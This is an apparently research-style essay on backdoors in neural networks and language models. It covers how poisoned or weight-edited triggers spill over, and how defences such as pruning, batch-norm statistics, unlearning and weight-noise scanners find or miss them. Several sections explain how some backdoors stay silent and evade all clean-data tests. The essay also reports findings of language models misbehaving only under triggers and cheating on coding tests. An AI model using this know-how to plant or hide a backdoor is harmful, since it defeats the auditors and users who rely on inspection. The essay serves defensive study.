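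The size of the effect depends on the model and on the backdoor's target. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the trigger shifted the distribution of labels, using a divergence that is zero when there is no shift. For spam detection, with "positive" as the backdoor's target, the divergence was 0.40 in BERT and 0.0015 in BART. Also training the backdoored model on other tasks, using correctly labeled examples that contained the trigger, nearly eliminated the effect in most cases. Like near-miss examples, this training teaches the model where the trigger should make no difference.

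All the disrupted entries contained the trigger, so this experiment did not measure leakage on clean inputs. The disruption still matters to ordinary users when the trigger is a common name, because they will type it themselves and get strange results on tasks the attacker did not intend to affect.

### Changes that do not need the trigger

Planting a backdoor can also alter a network's behaviour on clean inputs while the backdoor itself stays shut. This is spillover. We can separate it from false activation by comparing the backdoored network with one that never had a backdoor. On any clean input,

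total change in scores = effect of the backdoor pathway + effect of everything else that planting changed

The first term disappears if we hold the pathway's units at zero. A false activation occurs when this term is large enough to force the attacker's output. The second term, spillover, remains even with the units at zero. Cao and colleagues' ImageNet network lost 2.62 points of clean accuracy although its gate never opened on the test photographs, so the whole loss was spillover.

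The spiking networks probably show spillover as well. In a transformer trained on recordings of hand gestures, clean accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when the trigger squeezed all the events into one time step, and the attack succeeded every time. A trigger that shifted all the events in time succeeded on only 3% of recordings, so the network had hardly learned a backdoor, but clean accuracy still fell to 68%. That loss, which false activations can't explain, may have come from the altered recordings or from the switch from clean to poisoned data partway through training.

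In language models, the concern is that harmful behaviour learned behind a trigger will spread beyond the intended output. Kulumba and colleagues chose a harmless backdoor partly for this reason, citing *Thought Crime* (Chua and colleagues, 2025) and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that harmful triggers can degrade a model's behaviour more broadly.

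In their main experiment, which used no trigger, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before training. They also report that such training can produce models that misbehave only when a trigger word is present. Misbehaviour can therefore spread from insecure code to malicious advice and still appear only with the trigger. This widens the payload but isn't spillover, which requires the behaviour to reach inputs without the trigger.

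A mixture of harmful and ordinary training data can create an unintended trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were harmful.

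The fishing answers resemble false activations more than spillover, because they depend on a cue that recalls the harmful training examples. Insecure code produced a larger gap. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in a coding task. The ordinary conversation thus hid the behaviour on general questions without removing it.

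How far a behaviour spreads also depends on how the model represents the context in which it learned that behaviour. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 language models, each with a fixed instruction at the start of every example. They define narrowness as the rate of the learned behaviour under that instruction minus its average rate under other instructions. A model that shows the behaviour 90% of the time under its training instruction and an average of 30% under others has a narrowness of 60 points.

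Behaviours spread more widely when the model's activations under the training instruction were close to those under its default settings. The distance between the two correlated with narrowness, the degree to which a behaviour stayed confined to the training instruction, at 0.72 in one family of models and 0.59 in the other. Zhao and colleagues also reduced the distance directly and found that behaviours spread more. They first trained a model to respond to a "playful" instruction as it would by default, then taught it a new behaviour under that instruction. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for agreeing with users' wrong answers, and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating on coding tests.

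Backdoors planted by ordinary poisoning may spill over less than this. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, every training example begins with the same text, so training never penalises the behaviour when that text is missing. In ordinary poisoning, most of the training data are clean and correctly labelled, so training does penalise the behaviour when the trigger is missing. This discourages spillover on inputs similar to the clean examples, but constrains the model's responses to unfamiliar inputs much less.

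## What traces does a backdoor leave in the response to clean data?

A backdoor that keeps its units at zero on clean inputs leaves a trace, because the network then contains units that seem to do nothing. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu et al., 2018) built one of the earliest defences on this idea. The defender ranks the units in the last convolutional layer by their average output on clean examples, then deletes them, least active first, until clean accuracy has fallen by a chosen amount. This requires access to the network's internals and some clean data, but no knowledge of the trigger. Riaño and colleagues later tried this kind of pruning on spiking networks.

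Liu and colleagues tried deleting units from three backdoored networks. One recognised faces and had a pair of sunglasses as its trigger. Another recognised spoken digits and had a noise pattern as its trigger. The third detected traffic signs and misread those bearing a sticky note. Deletion went through roughly three phases. The first units deleted responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so nothing changed. The next ones responded only to the trigger, so attack success collapsed while clean accuracy held up. After that, the defender was deleting units the network needed for clean inputs, and clean accuracy fell.

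The results below are attack success rates. Pruning stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

| Network | No defence | Pruning | Retraining on clean data | Pruning, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Attack success fell only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been removed. In the spoken-digit network, whose last convolutional layer has 256 units, that would be 174 to 210 units. Most of the quiet units therefore had nothing to do with the backdoor. Earlier work on shrinking networks had found a similar surplus in networks without backdoors, so the presence of many quiet units is not evidence of an attack.

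The order of deletion also suggests that the backdoor units responded slightly to some clean inputs. They were deleted late, so their average output on clean data must have been at least as high as that of most other quiet units. This inference doesn't hold if many units were tied at exactly zero.

According to Liu and colleagues, retraining alone often fails because clean examples cannot change the weights of a unit whose output is zero on those examples. But the retraining column shows that it completely removed the face network's backdoor. Either the backdoor units responded to some clean faces, or retraining changed the layers around them.

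Units that detect rare but legitimate features cause false alarms because they seldom respond to clean images. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on the 0.1% of images that show fog and 0 on the rest. Its average output is 0.01, so it ranks below a useless unit that always outputs 0.02. If a defender has 500 clean images, there is a 61% chance that none of them show fog and the unit never responds.

Dormancy is an unusual trace because it gets stronger as the backdoor gets quieter. It requires the backdoor's pathway to be silent or nearly silent on clean inputs, so it disappears when the trigger works through units that clean inputs also activate. When Liu and colleagues trained networks to share units this way, pruning destroyed clean accuracy before it removed the backdoor. In the face recognition network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time attack success dropped.

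### A record of the poisoned training data

Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales the signal at each unit during training using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch of examples. It also keeps a running average of both numbers, and the finished network uses these averages to rescale the signal for every new input. If some training examples carried a trigger, the stored averages reflect both clean and poisoned examples.

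Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, found that clean and triggered images produced nearly the same distribution of pre-activations in most units of a backdoored ResNet-18. In the backdoor units, the triggered images formed a second hump, well away from the clean one. Zheng and colleagues model each hump as a normal distribution and derive two tests from this mixture.

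The first test assumes the defender has the poisoned training set. The defender rescales each unit's pre-activations to a variance of 1 and measures the entropy of their distribution. At that variance, a normal distribution has the highest possible entropy, 1.42, and a distribution with two humps has less. The defender then deletes the units whose entropy is unusually low for their layer.

The second test needs only the finished network and some clean data. The defender measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each unit's signal on clean examples, and compares them with the stored values μ̃ and σ̃. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. For two normal distributions it is

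D = ln(σ̃/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ̃)²]/(2σ̃²) − 1/2

In the earlier normal model, the trigger detector's weighted sum has a mean of 0 on clean inputs and 6 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. At a poison rate of ε, the stored mean is 6ε and the stored variance is 1 + 36ε(1 − ε).

| Poison rate | Stored mean | Stored standard deviation | KL divergence | Entropy shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
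| 10% | 0.60 | 2.06 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 1.65 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 1.16 | 0.022 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

When poison is very rare, cutting the poison rate tenfold weakens the clean-data trace about a hundredfold, because the divergence is about ε²(m⁴/4 + m²/2), where ε is the poison rate and m is the distance between the two humps. The entropy shortfall shrinks only about tenfold when the poison rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, because a defender who holds the poisoned examples can see the second hump directly, not just its effect on an average.

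Sampling noise limits how small a trace the test can detect. Even if the stored values are exactly right for clean data, a sample of n independent clean values gives an average divergence of about 1/n. With 500 values, this is 0.002, well below the trace at a poison rate of 1% but six times the trace at 0.1%. A convolutional unit produces a value at every position in the image, so each image supplies several values, although neighbouring ones are correlated.

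Those extra positions also dilute the trace of a small trigger. If a layer has 16 positions and a patch affects only one, a poison rate of 10% makes 0.6% of the unit's values abnormal, and the divergence falls from 0.38 to about 0.01. A trigger that covers the whole image can avoid this dilution.

Zheng and colleagues deleted every unit whose divergence was more than three standard deviations above its layer's average. They used 500 clean images from CIFAR-10 and networks trained at a poison rate of 10%.

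| Trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 93.86% | 93.60% | 100.00% | 1.60% |
| Small patch, poisoned images correctly labelled | 94.99% | 94.14% | 98.83% | 7.03% |
| Slight warping | 94.11% | 94.05% | 99.67% | 3.39% |
| Faint picture blended in | 94.17% | 94.17% | 99.62% | 2.71% |
| Artificial reflection | 94.24% | 93.69% | 98.40% | 6.48% |
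| Different pattern for each image | 93.87% | 93.15% | 97.91% | 0.64% |

Ten clean images were enough for three of the attacks Zheng and colleagues examined. The reflection trigger needed more, and they suspect that its two humps lie closer together. It was also the hardest case on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where attack success fell only from 80.61% to 23.79%. At a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the test left the reflection backdoor with a success rate of 21% but brought the other working backdoors below 10%. They did not try poison rates as low as 0.1%, where the trace should be almost gone.

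These results show that the test can find backdoor units in a backdoored network, but not that it can determine whether a network has a backdoor. A cut-off relative to the layer's average also flags units in networks without a backdoor. Under the normal model, the chance part of the divergence follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The cut-off is then four times the mean, and e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of the units in a clean network exceed it. That is about nine units in a layer of 512, so nine flagged units don't prove an attack. Deleting them probably does little harm, since clean accuracy in the table never fell by more than 0.85 points.

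Differences between the defender's data and the training data cause larger false alarms. If the defender's clean photographs are slightly brighter than the training photographs and raise a unit's mean by 0.2 standard deviations, the divergence is 0.02, about the same as with 1% poison in the example. Such a shift may affect many units at once, which the relative cut-off partly corrects. False alarms from a rare but unpoisoned group of training images are harder to rule out. If 5% of the training photographs were taken at night and the defender tests with daytime ones, a unit that detects darkness can show the same two humps as a trigger detector.

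The mismatch is compatible with all three levels of silence, because a backdoor unit can output zero on every clean image and still have stored values that reflect the poisoned images. This makes the trace valuable, but only training on poisoned data produces it. A backdoor planted by editing weights leaves no such mixture, although a careless edit could leave stored values that no longer fit the new weights. Many language models also lack this trace because they use layer normalization, which calculates its statistics for each input and stores none. Someone who controls the finished network can also rewrite the stored values without changing what the network computes.

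### Training in reverse

A defender can also perturb the network and measure how much each unit changes. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) used unlearning, which reverses training by changing the weights at each step to raise the loss. They unlearned clean images until accuracy fell to 10%, chance level for ten classes, and then summed the absolute changes in each unit's weights.

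When backdoored networks were made to unlearn clean images, the units that changed most also tended to change most when the same networks were made to unlearn triggered images. Clean images alone can therefore help identify units that matter to the backdoor.

The size of the gradient may explain why. A step changes a unit's weights in proportion to how strongly the unit's output affects the loss. In the earlier stop-sign example, the backdoor's last unit output 0.5 on a clean sign and fed the speed-limit score through a weight of 5. Raising that unit's output by 1 adds 5 to a wrong score, which can quickly make a correct answer wrong. Other things being equal, reverse training changes this unit's weights five times as much as those of a unit with an outgoing weight of 1. Lin and colleagues' measurements fit this account. As the networks unlearned clean images, the units whose weights changed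 most came to respond more strongly to the trigger.

This trace appears only if the backdoor's pathway is at least partly active on clean inputs. Unlearning clean images cannot change a silent unit, at least until changes elsewhere in the network activate it, so Cao and colleagues' hand-built switch would start at the bottom of the ranking.

Pruning looks for backdoor units among those that barely respond to clean data, while unlearning looks among those that must respond to it. Lin and colleagues compared the two by replacing average clean activation with their unlearning-based ranking in the fine-pruning method. Their ranking reduced attack success further than average clean activation did for most of the eight attacks they tried. They also measured which units' activation changed most when they added the trigger, and their ranking overlapped with those units more than four other rankings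 did.

Neither assumption holds for every backdoor, though. In Lin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-pruning reduced the success rate of the warping attack to 1.09% but left that of the blended-picture attack at 99.26%. Zheng and colleagues got similar results for both attacks. The two studies differ on the small-patch attack, which had a success rate after fine-pruning of 57.13% in one and 2.97% in the other. They used slightly different networks and different patches, so even two backdoors of the same type may differ in how dormant their units are.

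Lin and colleagues' full defence sets many of the most-changed weights to zero and then retrains the network on clean data, with a penalty on large gradients. In the network with the patch trigger, zeroing the weights cut attack success from 95% to zero but also lowered clean accuracy from 91.32% to 80.94%, which means that those weights also helped the network classify clean inputs. Retraining restored clean accuracy to 90.72%, and attack success rose only to between 1% and 2%. Across all eight attacks, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 97.29% to 2.18%, while ordinary retraining alone reduced it to 34.75%.

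All of these networks had a poison rate of 10%. The defence also worked at 5% but was less effective at 1%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the weight changes of backdoor units are less distinct at that rate.

A second reported trace is the size of the gradients. During unlearning on clean images, units in backdoored networks had a larger average gradient than units in a network without a backdoor. The highest average activation of any unit in the examined layer was also larger, at 1.71 in a backdoored network (measured on clean and triggered images together) compared with 0.57 in the network without a backdoor.

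To use this as a test, a defender would need to know how large the gradients of a clean network should be, which depends on the training time, the learning rate and how well the network fits the data. Lin and colleagues use the finding to design the retraining penalty and do not give a false alarm rate for such a test. They did run the whole defence on clean networks, which lost little accuracy. But the defence always deletes some weights, so running it does not show whether a network had a backdoor.

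A backdoor detector that seemed flawless can raise false alarms when the training recipe changes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that reads the weights of language models without running clean data. Its original false alarm rate had been measured only on models trained with one recipe. Two models without backdoors, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the alarm threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, leaving none among six models without backdoors. Gradients and unlearning changes also depend on the training recipe, so they would need a similar correction.

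### Drift in an object detector's candidate boxes

The drift in object detectors' candidate boxes, described at the beginning, violates score silence. Wang and colleagues test for this drift by computing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the class counts and the training frequencies. They flag the detector if the divergence exceeds a threshold. The test requires the candidate boxes and the training frequencies, but no access to the weights.

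The test found 204 of 216 backdoored detectors. The researchers compared these with 72 honest ones in twelve groups, and only one group produced a false alarm, from one of its 18 honest detectors. With only 18 honest detectors in a group, however, a result of no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. On 360 further detectors with other attacks and architectures, the test scored a backdoored detector higher than an honest one 87% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

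The direction of the drift matched the attack. Backdoors that relabel objects as a target class or insert objects of that class raised the class's share of the boxes, and a backdoor that makes objects of one class disappear lowered that class's share. A general loss of quality from poisoned training is therefore less likely to explain the drift.

Poisoned labels could cause such a drift by making the target class more common in the training data. Suppose a class accounts for 5% of the objects in the clean training images, and the attacker poisons 10% of the images by labelling every object in them as that class. If each image has the same number of objects, the class now makes up 14.5% of the labels. A network that separated triggered images perfectly from clean ones would still predict the class for 5% of objects in clean images. Any drift towards 14.5% means that the poisoned labels have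 affected its predictions on clean images too. The drift can be visible because a detector has many classes and the test measures each one, whereas the margin shifts in a two-class problem would cancel out in overall accuracy.

Mislabelled training data without a trigger, or an incorrect published table of class frequencies, could cause the same drift. The choice of clean images matters even more. For Faster R-CNN, a detector that classifies cropped regions of an image, the test classified 96.30% of networks correctly on one dataset when the clean images were single cropped objects. With whole photographs, its accuracy was 67.59%, not far above chance. On another dataset, doubling the minimum confidence for counting a box, from 0.0005 to 0.001, lowered accuracy from 95.37% to 67.59%. A defender who cannot tune these settings on known backdoors should expect more errors than the headline figures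 suggest.

### Error rates with only a few clean images

Some recent detectors use clean images mainly as a baseline. They search for an artificial input that gives one class the largest possible lead over the others, and flag the network if one class's lead is abnormally large. A backdoor's target class can often reach such a lead because the search finds an input that activates the trigger's pathway. But a class the backdoor doesn't target can also reach a large lead if its features are very distinctive, which either causes a false alarm or hides the real target among other classes with large leads.

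In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) use ten clean images per class to make a backdoor's target class easier to distinguish from the other, honest classes. In a simple linear classifier, the weights for an honest class are a combination of that class's training examples. If the detector searches for a high-scoring input only in directions perpendicular to those examples, the best score it can find for the class is zero. The target class's weights also contain poisoned examples from other classes, so part of its score remains. In a deep network, the method penalises artificial inputs that resemble the clean images of the class under test.

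Several detectors were tested on backdoors planted with about the lowest poison rate that still worked. Each false alarm rate comes from five runs on each of ten networks without backdoors. The last column shows results for a patch backdoor with a poison rate of 0.1%, which counts as found only if the detector also identified the right target class.

| Detector | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, traffic signs | False alarms, Tiny ImageNet | Patch backdoors found, CIFAR-10 |
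|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lead, with clean images as baseline | 4% | 14% | 12% | 92% |
| Largest lead, no clean images | 14% | 24% | 22% | 82% |
| Neural Cleanse (searches for a small trigger) | 28% | 38% | 90% | 90% |
| UNICORN (searches for many kinds of trigger) | 48% | 54% | not tested | 54% |

UNICORN flagged clean networks almost as often as backdoored ones. Its original paper had reported 95% detection at a poison rate of 5%, so a low poison rate weakens this kind of evidence too. The best detector in the table found only 36% of backdoors whose trigger slightly coarsened the image's colours.

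Training on near-misses also made backdoors harder to find. Yang and colleagues planted patch backdoors that affect only one source class, and the best detector found 96% of them. It found 70% when the training data also contained near-misses, in this case triggered images from other classes with their correct labels.

Other tests confirm that a detector's performance depends heavily on the networks it is tested on. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) reports that the unmodified largest-lead method reached only about 60% accuracy in a contest to find backdoored image classifiers using clean data equal to 1% of the training set. Yu, Fang and colleagues ran seven earlier detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean classifiers in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026). One, which uses training data to search for triggers, found 44% of the backdoors and falsely flagged 13% of the clean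 networks. Another, which needs no data, found 88% but falsely flagged 59%.

Yu and colleagues' own detector uses only the weights and biases of the final layer, not the response to clean data. It found 97.17% of the backdoors with a false alarm rate of 0.95%, and 97.22% with a rate of 4.19% on a larger collection. They had first tuned it on 1,024 other networks already known to be clean or backdoored, which few defenders could do for an unfamiliar architecture. Their standard poison rate was 10%, so the results do not show whether the final-layer trace is still detectable at 0.1%, where the batch-normalization trace almost disappears.

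## What can a defender do when clean data show nothing?

A defender can learn very little from clean data about the backdoor that Cao and colleagues built by editing weights. Its switch activated on almost none of their clean test images, the stored batch-normalization averages contain no trace of a trigger, and many harmless units are as inactive on clean inputs as the units in the backdoor's pathway.

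### A limit on clean tests

Cao and colleagues prove that some kinds of test cannot find this backdoor. If a defender runs a network on inputs that don't open the gate and judges it by its outputs alone, the verdict will be the same for the backdoored network as for that network with the pathway's units deleted (Proposition 1).

The proof uses their Theorem 1, which states that deleting the pathway's units changes no output on these inputs. The test therefore receives the same numbers from both networks and must return the same verdict. If the test involves random choices, each verdict has the same probability for both networks.

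Any test of outputs on clean inputs that flags the backdoored network will also falsely flag the same network without the backdoor pathway. If the test flags 5% of such clean networks, it will find 5% of these backdoors. Using more clean inputs or a more sophisticated analysis of the outputs doesn't help.

Proposition 2 extends the limit to tests that use input gradients, which measure how the outputs respond to a slight change in each pixel. If the patch's weighted distance from the trigger is greater than the switch's margin λ, a small enough change to the image still leaves the gate shut. The two networks then give the same outputs for the image and for all images close enough to it, so their gradients at that image are equal.

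A silent trigger is a problem for defences such as Neural Cleanse, which use gradients to search for a small pattern that forces one class. In the nine-pixel example, the gradient contains information about the trigger only when the patch is within a distance of 0.1 of it, and only about 3 in 10¹⁵ possible patches are that close. The propositions don't apply if a defender constructs an input that opens the gate, but following the output's gradient is a poor way to construct one.

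Retraining on clean data has a similar limit. By Proposition 3, if no training input opens the gate, the gradient of the loss is zero for every pathway weight and bias, so training leaves them unchanged. The later pathway units have a pre-activation of exactly zero on clean inputs, so the proof holds only if the ReLU's slope at zero is taken to be zero, as it is in common software. The proof also doesn't cover weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights a little at every step. But the weights would have to shrink a long way to disable the backdoor, because in the standard version of the attack the trigger adds 100 to the target class's score and subtracts 100 from every other score.

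Cao and colleagues report that their backdoor got past six existing defences on handwritten digits, in some cases after they adapted it. One of the six repeatedly searches for a damaging pattern and retrains the network to resist it. On CIFAR-10, this defence reduced the attack success rate to 10% but also lowered clean accuracy from 80.15% to 18.59%.

The proofs leave several other options open. One is to compare the backdoored network with the original, if the defender can obtain it. The proofs don't cover this case because they only consider the backdoored network and the same network minus a few units. Checking the backdoored file against the original would reveal the edited weights, and the two networks' outputs would differ even on clean images. The backdoored ImageNet network, for example, makes 1,310 extra errors.

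A defender can also examine the weights. The patch that most activates a first-layer unit is white wherever the unit's weights are positive and black elsewhere. Cao and colleagues use the same rule to choose the trigger. The first layer of their ResNet-18 has 64 filters, so a defender could make 64 patches, paste each one onto a few clean images, and check whether any patch makes the network give all of them the same label. Cao and colleagues do not try this test. It would miss a trigger detector deeper in the network, because no simple formula gives the input that most activates a deep unit.

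Two simpler checks look for an unusual number of zero weights and for first-layer units that never respond to clean data. A modified version of the attack avoids both, but the proofs for the original attack don't cover it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain simple kinds of network from any efficient inspection.

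### What zero activations in 10,000 images prove

The propositions assume that no test input opens the gate, but a defender can only estimate how often inputs will open it in use. If a gate opens on a share p of clean inputs, the chance that it stays shut on n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. At a higher rate, at least one of the n inputs would very probably have opened the gate.

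| Clean inputs tested, none of which opens the gate | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Activations per day at that rate, with a million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 60 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even if a test on 10,000 images produces no activations, a large service could still have as many as 300 accidental activations a day. One activation in 10,000 images, as in the clothing network, raises the highest plausible rate to about 0.05%.

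The bound holds only if the test inputs resemble those the network will receive in use. Wenger and colleagues' clean photographs showed nobody in a hat, so testing more photographs like them could not have revealed that hats set off the bandana backdoor. The bound also doesn't cover triggered inputs. An attacker wants a gate that never opens on clean data, but a harmless unit that detects something very rare gives the same test result.

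### Forcing the gate open

A defender who can change the network's internal signals doesn't need an input that activates the backdoor. *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) sets the outputs of units directly, though this scanner failed to find Veldanda and Garg's two-shape backdoor.

ABS runs the network on a clean image and records the output of every unit. It then picks one unit, holds the rest of its layer at the recorded values, and tries a range of outputs for that unit while tracking every class's score. It repeats this for at least one image per class. ABS flags a unit as suspicious if it can raise one class's score far more than any other class's, whichever image the network is given.

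Cao and colleagues' switch should stand out in this test, although they did not try it. Raising the switch's output from 0 to 0.1 has the same effect as adding the trigger to the input, so the target class gains 200 points on every other class. Being silent on clean images does not hide the switch, because ABS skips the part of it that compares the input with the trigger.

Some units in networks without a backdoor can also force a class. ABS therefore takes its ten highest-ranked candidate units and searches for an input pattern that activates each one while changing the rest of its layer as little as possible. Such a pattern is usually hard to find in a network without a backdoor because the units respond to overlapping parts of the input. If a unit's output is zero on clean inputs, the search should follow its pre-activation, which rises steadily as the patch gets closer to the trigger,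 rather than its output, which stays at zero.

ABS applies each pattern to other clean images and scores it by the share that the network then gives the suspected target label. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without, using one clean image per class. The scores they report for the backdoored networks are all 90% or higher, except for one of 77%. For seven groups of 20 of the networks without backdoors, the highest score in each group ranged from 33% to 80%.

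In some clean networks that scored 80%, the pattern resembled a deer's antlers. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the networks had learned to rely on them, and pasting antlers onto another image was often enough to produce the label "deer". A cut-off of 85% would avoid flagging these networks but miss the backdoored traffic-sign detector that scored 77%. A clean detector of the same kind scored only 5%, so the right cut-off depends on the type of network.

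Testing units in pairs could also find backdoors that no single unit controls, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and the number of combinations grows quickly with group size.

### How noise in the weights can open a gate

A defender can raise a unit's bias instead of setting its output. In the nine-pixel example, the switch has a bias of −4.9, which is also its pre-activation on an all-black patch. With the attack's standard amplification, each 0.01 of the switch's output adds 10 points to the target class's score.

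| Rise in the bias | Pre-activation on an all-black patch | Switch output | Points added to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.8 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |

Raising the bias has no effect until it has risen by 4.9. A further rise of 0.1 makes the network treat an all-black patch as the trigger. Gates with less extreme thresholds need a smaller increase. In the earlier normal-distribution model of a trigger detector with a threshold of 3, raising the bias by 1 increases the share of clean inputs that fire the detector from 0.13% to 2.3%, and raising it by 2 increases the share to 16%.

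*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to all units at once. It multiplies all of a unit's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ. Each unit gets its own δ and ξ, limited in size by ε and chosen to make the network misclassify as many clean images as possible. The mistakes spread over many classes in a network without a backdoor, but in a backdoored one, the easiest way to cause mistakes is often to activate the backdoor's pathway, so they concentrate in the target class.

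We can work out how much of this noise a gate withstands if its inputs stay the same. Let W be the weighted sum of the unit's inputs and b its bias, so that its pre-activation is W + b. The noise can raise this to at most

W + b + ε(|W| + |b|)

A unit with a weighted sum of 2 and a bias of −3 has a pre-activation of −1, so it outputs zero. With an ε of 0.3, noise can raise the weighted sum to 2.6 and the bias to −2.1, and the unit then outputs 0.5. Noise of just over 20% is enough to activate this unit.

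The nine-pixel switch is much harder to open this way. It sits in the first layer, so noise elsewhere in the network cannot change its inputs. On a uniform mid-grey patch, its weighted sum is 0.5 and its pre-activation is −4.4, so the noise would have to exceed 81% to open it. On an all-black patch, only the bias contributes, and noise below 100% cannot open it. The method also chooses the noise by following gradients, which are zero for a shut gate, although it starts from random noise that may open some gates by chance. Xu and colleagues did not test BAN on backdoors that an attacker plants by editing weights, and this arithmetic suggests that it could miss them.

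Results from the noise alone varied from run to run, so BAN also trains a mask that divides the features entering the last layer into those the network needs for correct answers and the rest. It then discards the needed features, runs the noisy network again and checks whether the predictions concentrate in one class. A penalty on the mask's size prevents the mask from marking every feature as needed. An earlier detector, BTI-DBF, used a similar mask without the penalty and found only 5 of 20 networks with a patch backdoor. After Xu and colleagues added the penalty, it found 18.

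They compared BAN with other detectors on 300 backdoored and 60 clean CIFAR-10 networks, covering five attacks and three architectures.

| Detector | Backdoored networks found | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 290 of 300 | 0 of 60 |
| BTI-DBF with the added penalty | 260 of 300 | 9 of 60 |
| UNICORN | 243 of 300 | 20 of 60 |
| FeatureRE (searches for triggers among internal features) | 211 of 300 | 10 of 60 |
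| Neural Cleanse | 158 of 300 | 0 of 60 |

Averaged over all the groups of networks, BAN's accuracy was 97.22%, compared with 86.39% for the improved BTI-DBF. The largest gap between BAN and Neural Cleanse was on Nguyen and Tran's backdoor, which uses a different trigger for each image. BAN found 59 of the 60 networks with this backdoor, and Neural Cleanse found none. By the 3/n rule, zero false alarms in 60 clean networks is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 5%.

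The same noise can make retraining more effective. Ordinary retraining on clean data leaves a shut gate unchanged, but if the noise opens the gate, clean images with correct labels can fix it. Xu and colleagues retrained networks to classify clean images correctly both with and without the noise. Across five attacks on a ResNet-18, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.32% to 2.21%, while ordinary retraining reduced it only to 38.76%. For the patch backdoor, the success rate was 87.81% after ordinary retraining and 1.97% after retraining with noise. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.80% to 92.43%.

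### Waiting for the trigger

When an attacker uses the backdoor, the trigger has to pass through the network, and a defender can watch for it. One method, PatchCleanser, needs only the labels the network outputs. It covers part of the image, moves the cover around and checks whether the labels agree. If the cover hides the trigger, the backdoor doesn't activate and the label changes. Cao and colleagues found that PatchCleanser reduced their attack's success rate on ImageNet to the level of random guessing when the trigger was small, but other versions of the trigger evaded it.

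Defenders with access to a network's units can limit the trigger's effect on them. *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives each unit an upper limit and cuts off any output above it. The method learns these limits from a set of clean images equal in size to 5% of the training data. It lowers the limits as long as the loss in clean accuracy stays within an amount the defender has chosen to accept, and raises them when the loss is too large.

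In the made-up stop sign example from the beginning, the backdoor's last unit outputs 0.5 on the clean sign and 1.8 on the triggered one, and feeds the speed-limit score through a weight of 5. Limiting the unit's output to 0.5 reduces the speed-limit score on the triggered sign from 11.0 to 4.5, below the 6.0 for "stop", so the backdoor fails. If the unit instead output zero on all clean images, a defender could set the limit to zero without reducing clean accuracy, which would disable the pathway altogether.

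Clipping is less useful if the trigger's signal stays within the unit's clean range. In an earlier example, a unit outputs 4 on photographs of birds, and the network chooses "bird" whenever the output exceeds 3. A limit of 4 doesn't change the output on clean photographs, but a trigger that raises the unit to 4 still produces the label "bird". A limit low enough to stop the backdoor would also make the network worse at recognising birds.

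Cheng and colleagues argue that real triggers usually push units' outputs well beyond their range on clean images. In networks with 11 different backdoors, they found that the units most important for triggered images had much higher outputs on those images than on clean ones. UNIT outperformed seven other defences in tests on 14 attacks. Its limits on unit outputs can also suppress legitimate responses. For example, a unit that detects fog would get a limit of zero if none of the defender's images showed fog.

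### Flagging abnormal activity

A defender can also flag unusual activity instead of limiting it on every input. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models that classify texts. It measures the mean and standard deviation of each unit's output on clean texts, and counts an output as abnormal if it is more than three standard deviations from that unit's mean. A text looks suspicious if it produces many abnormal outputs.

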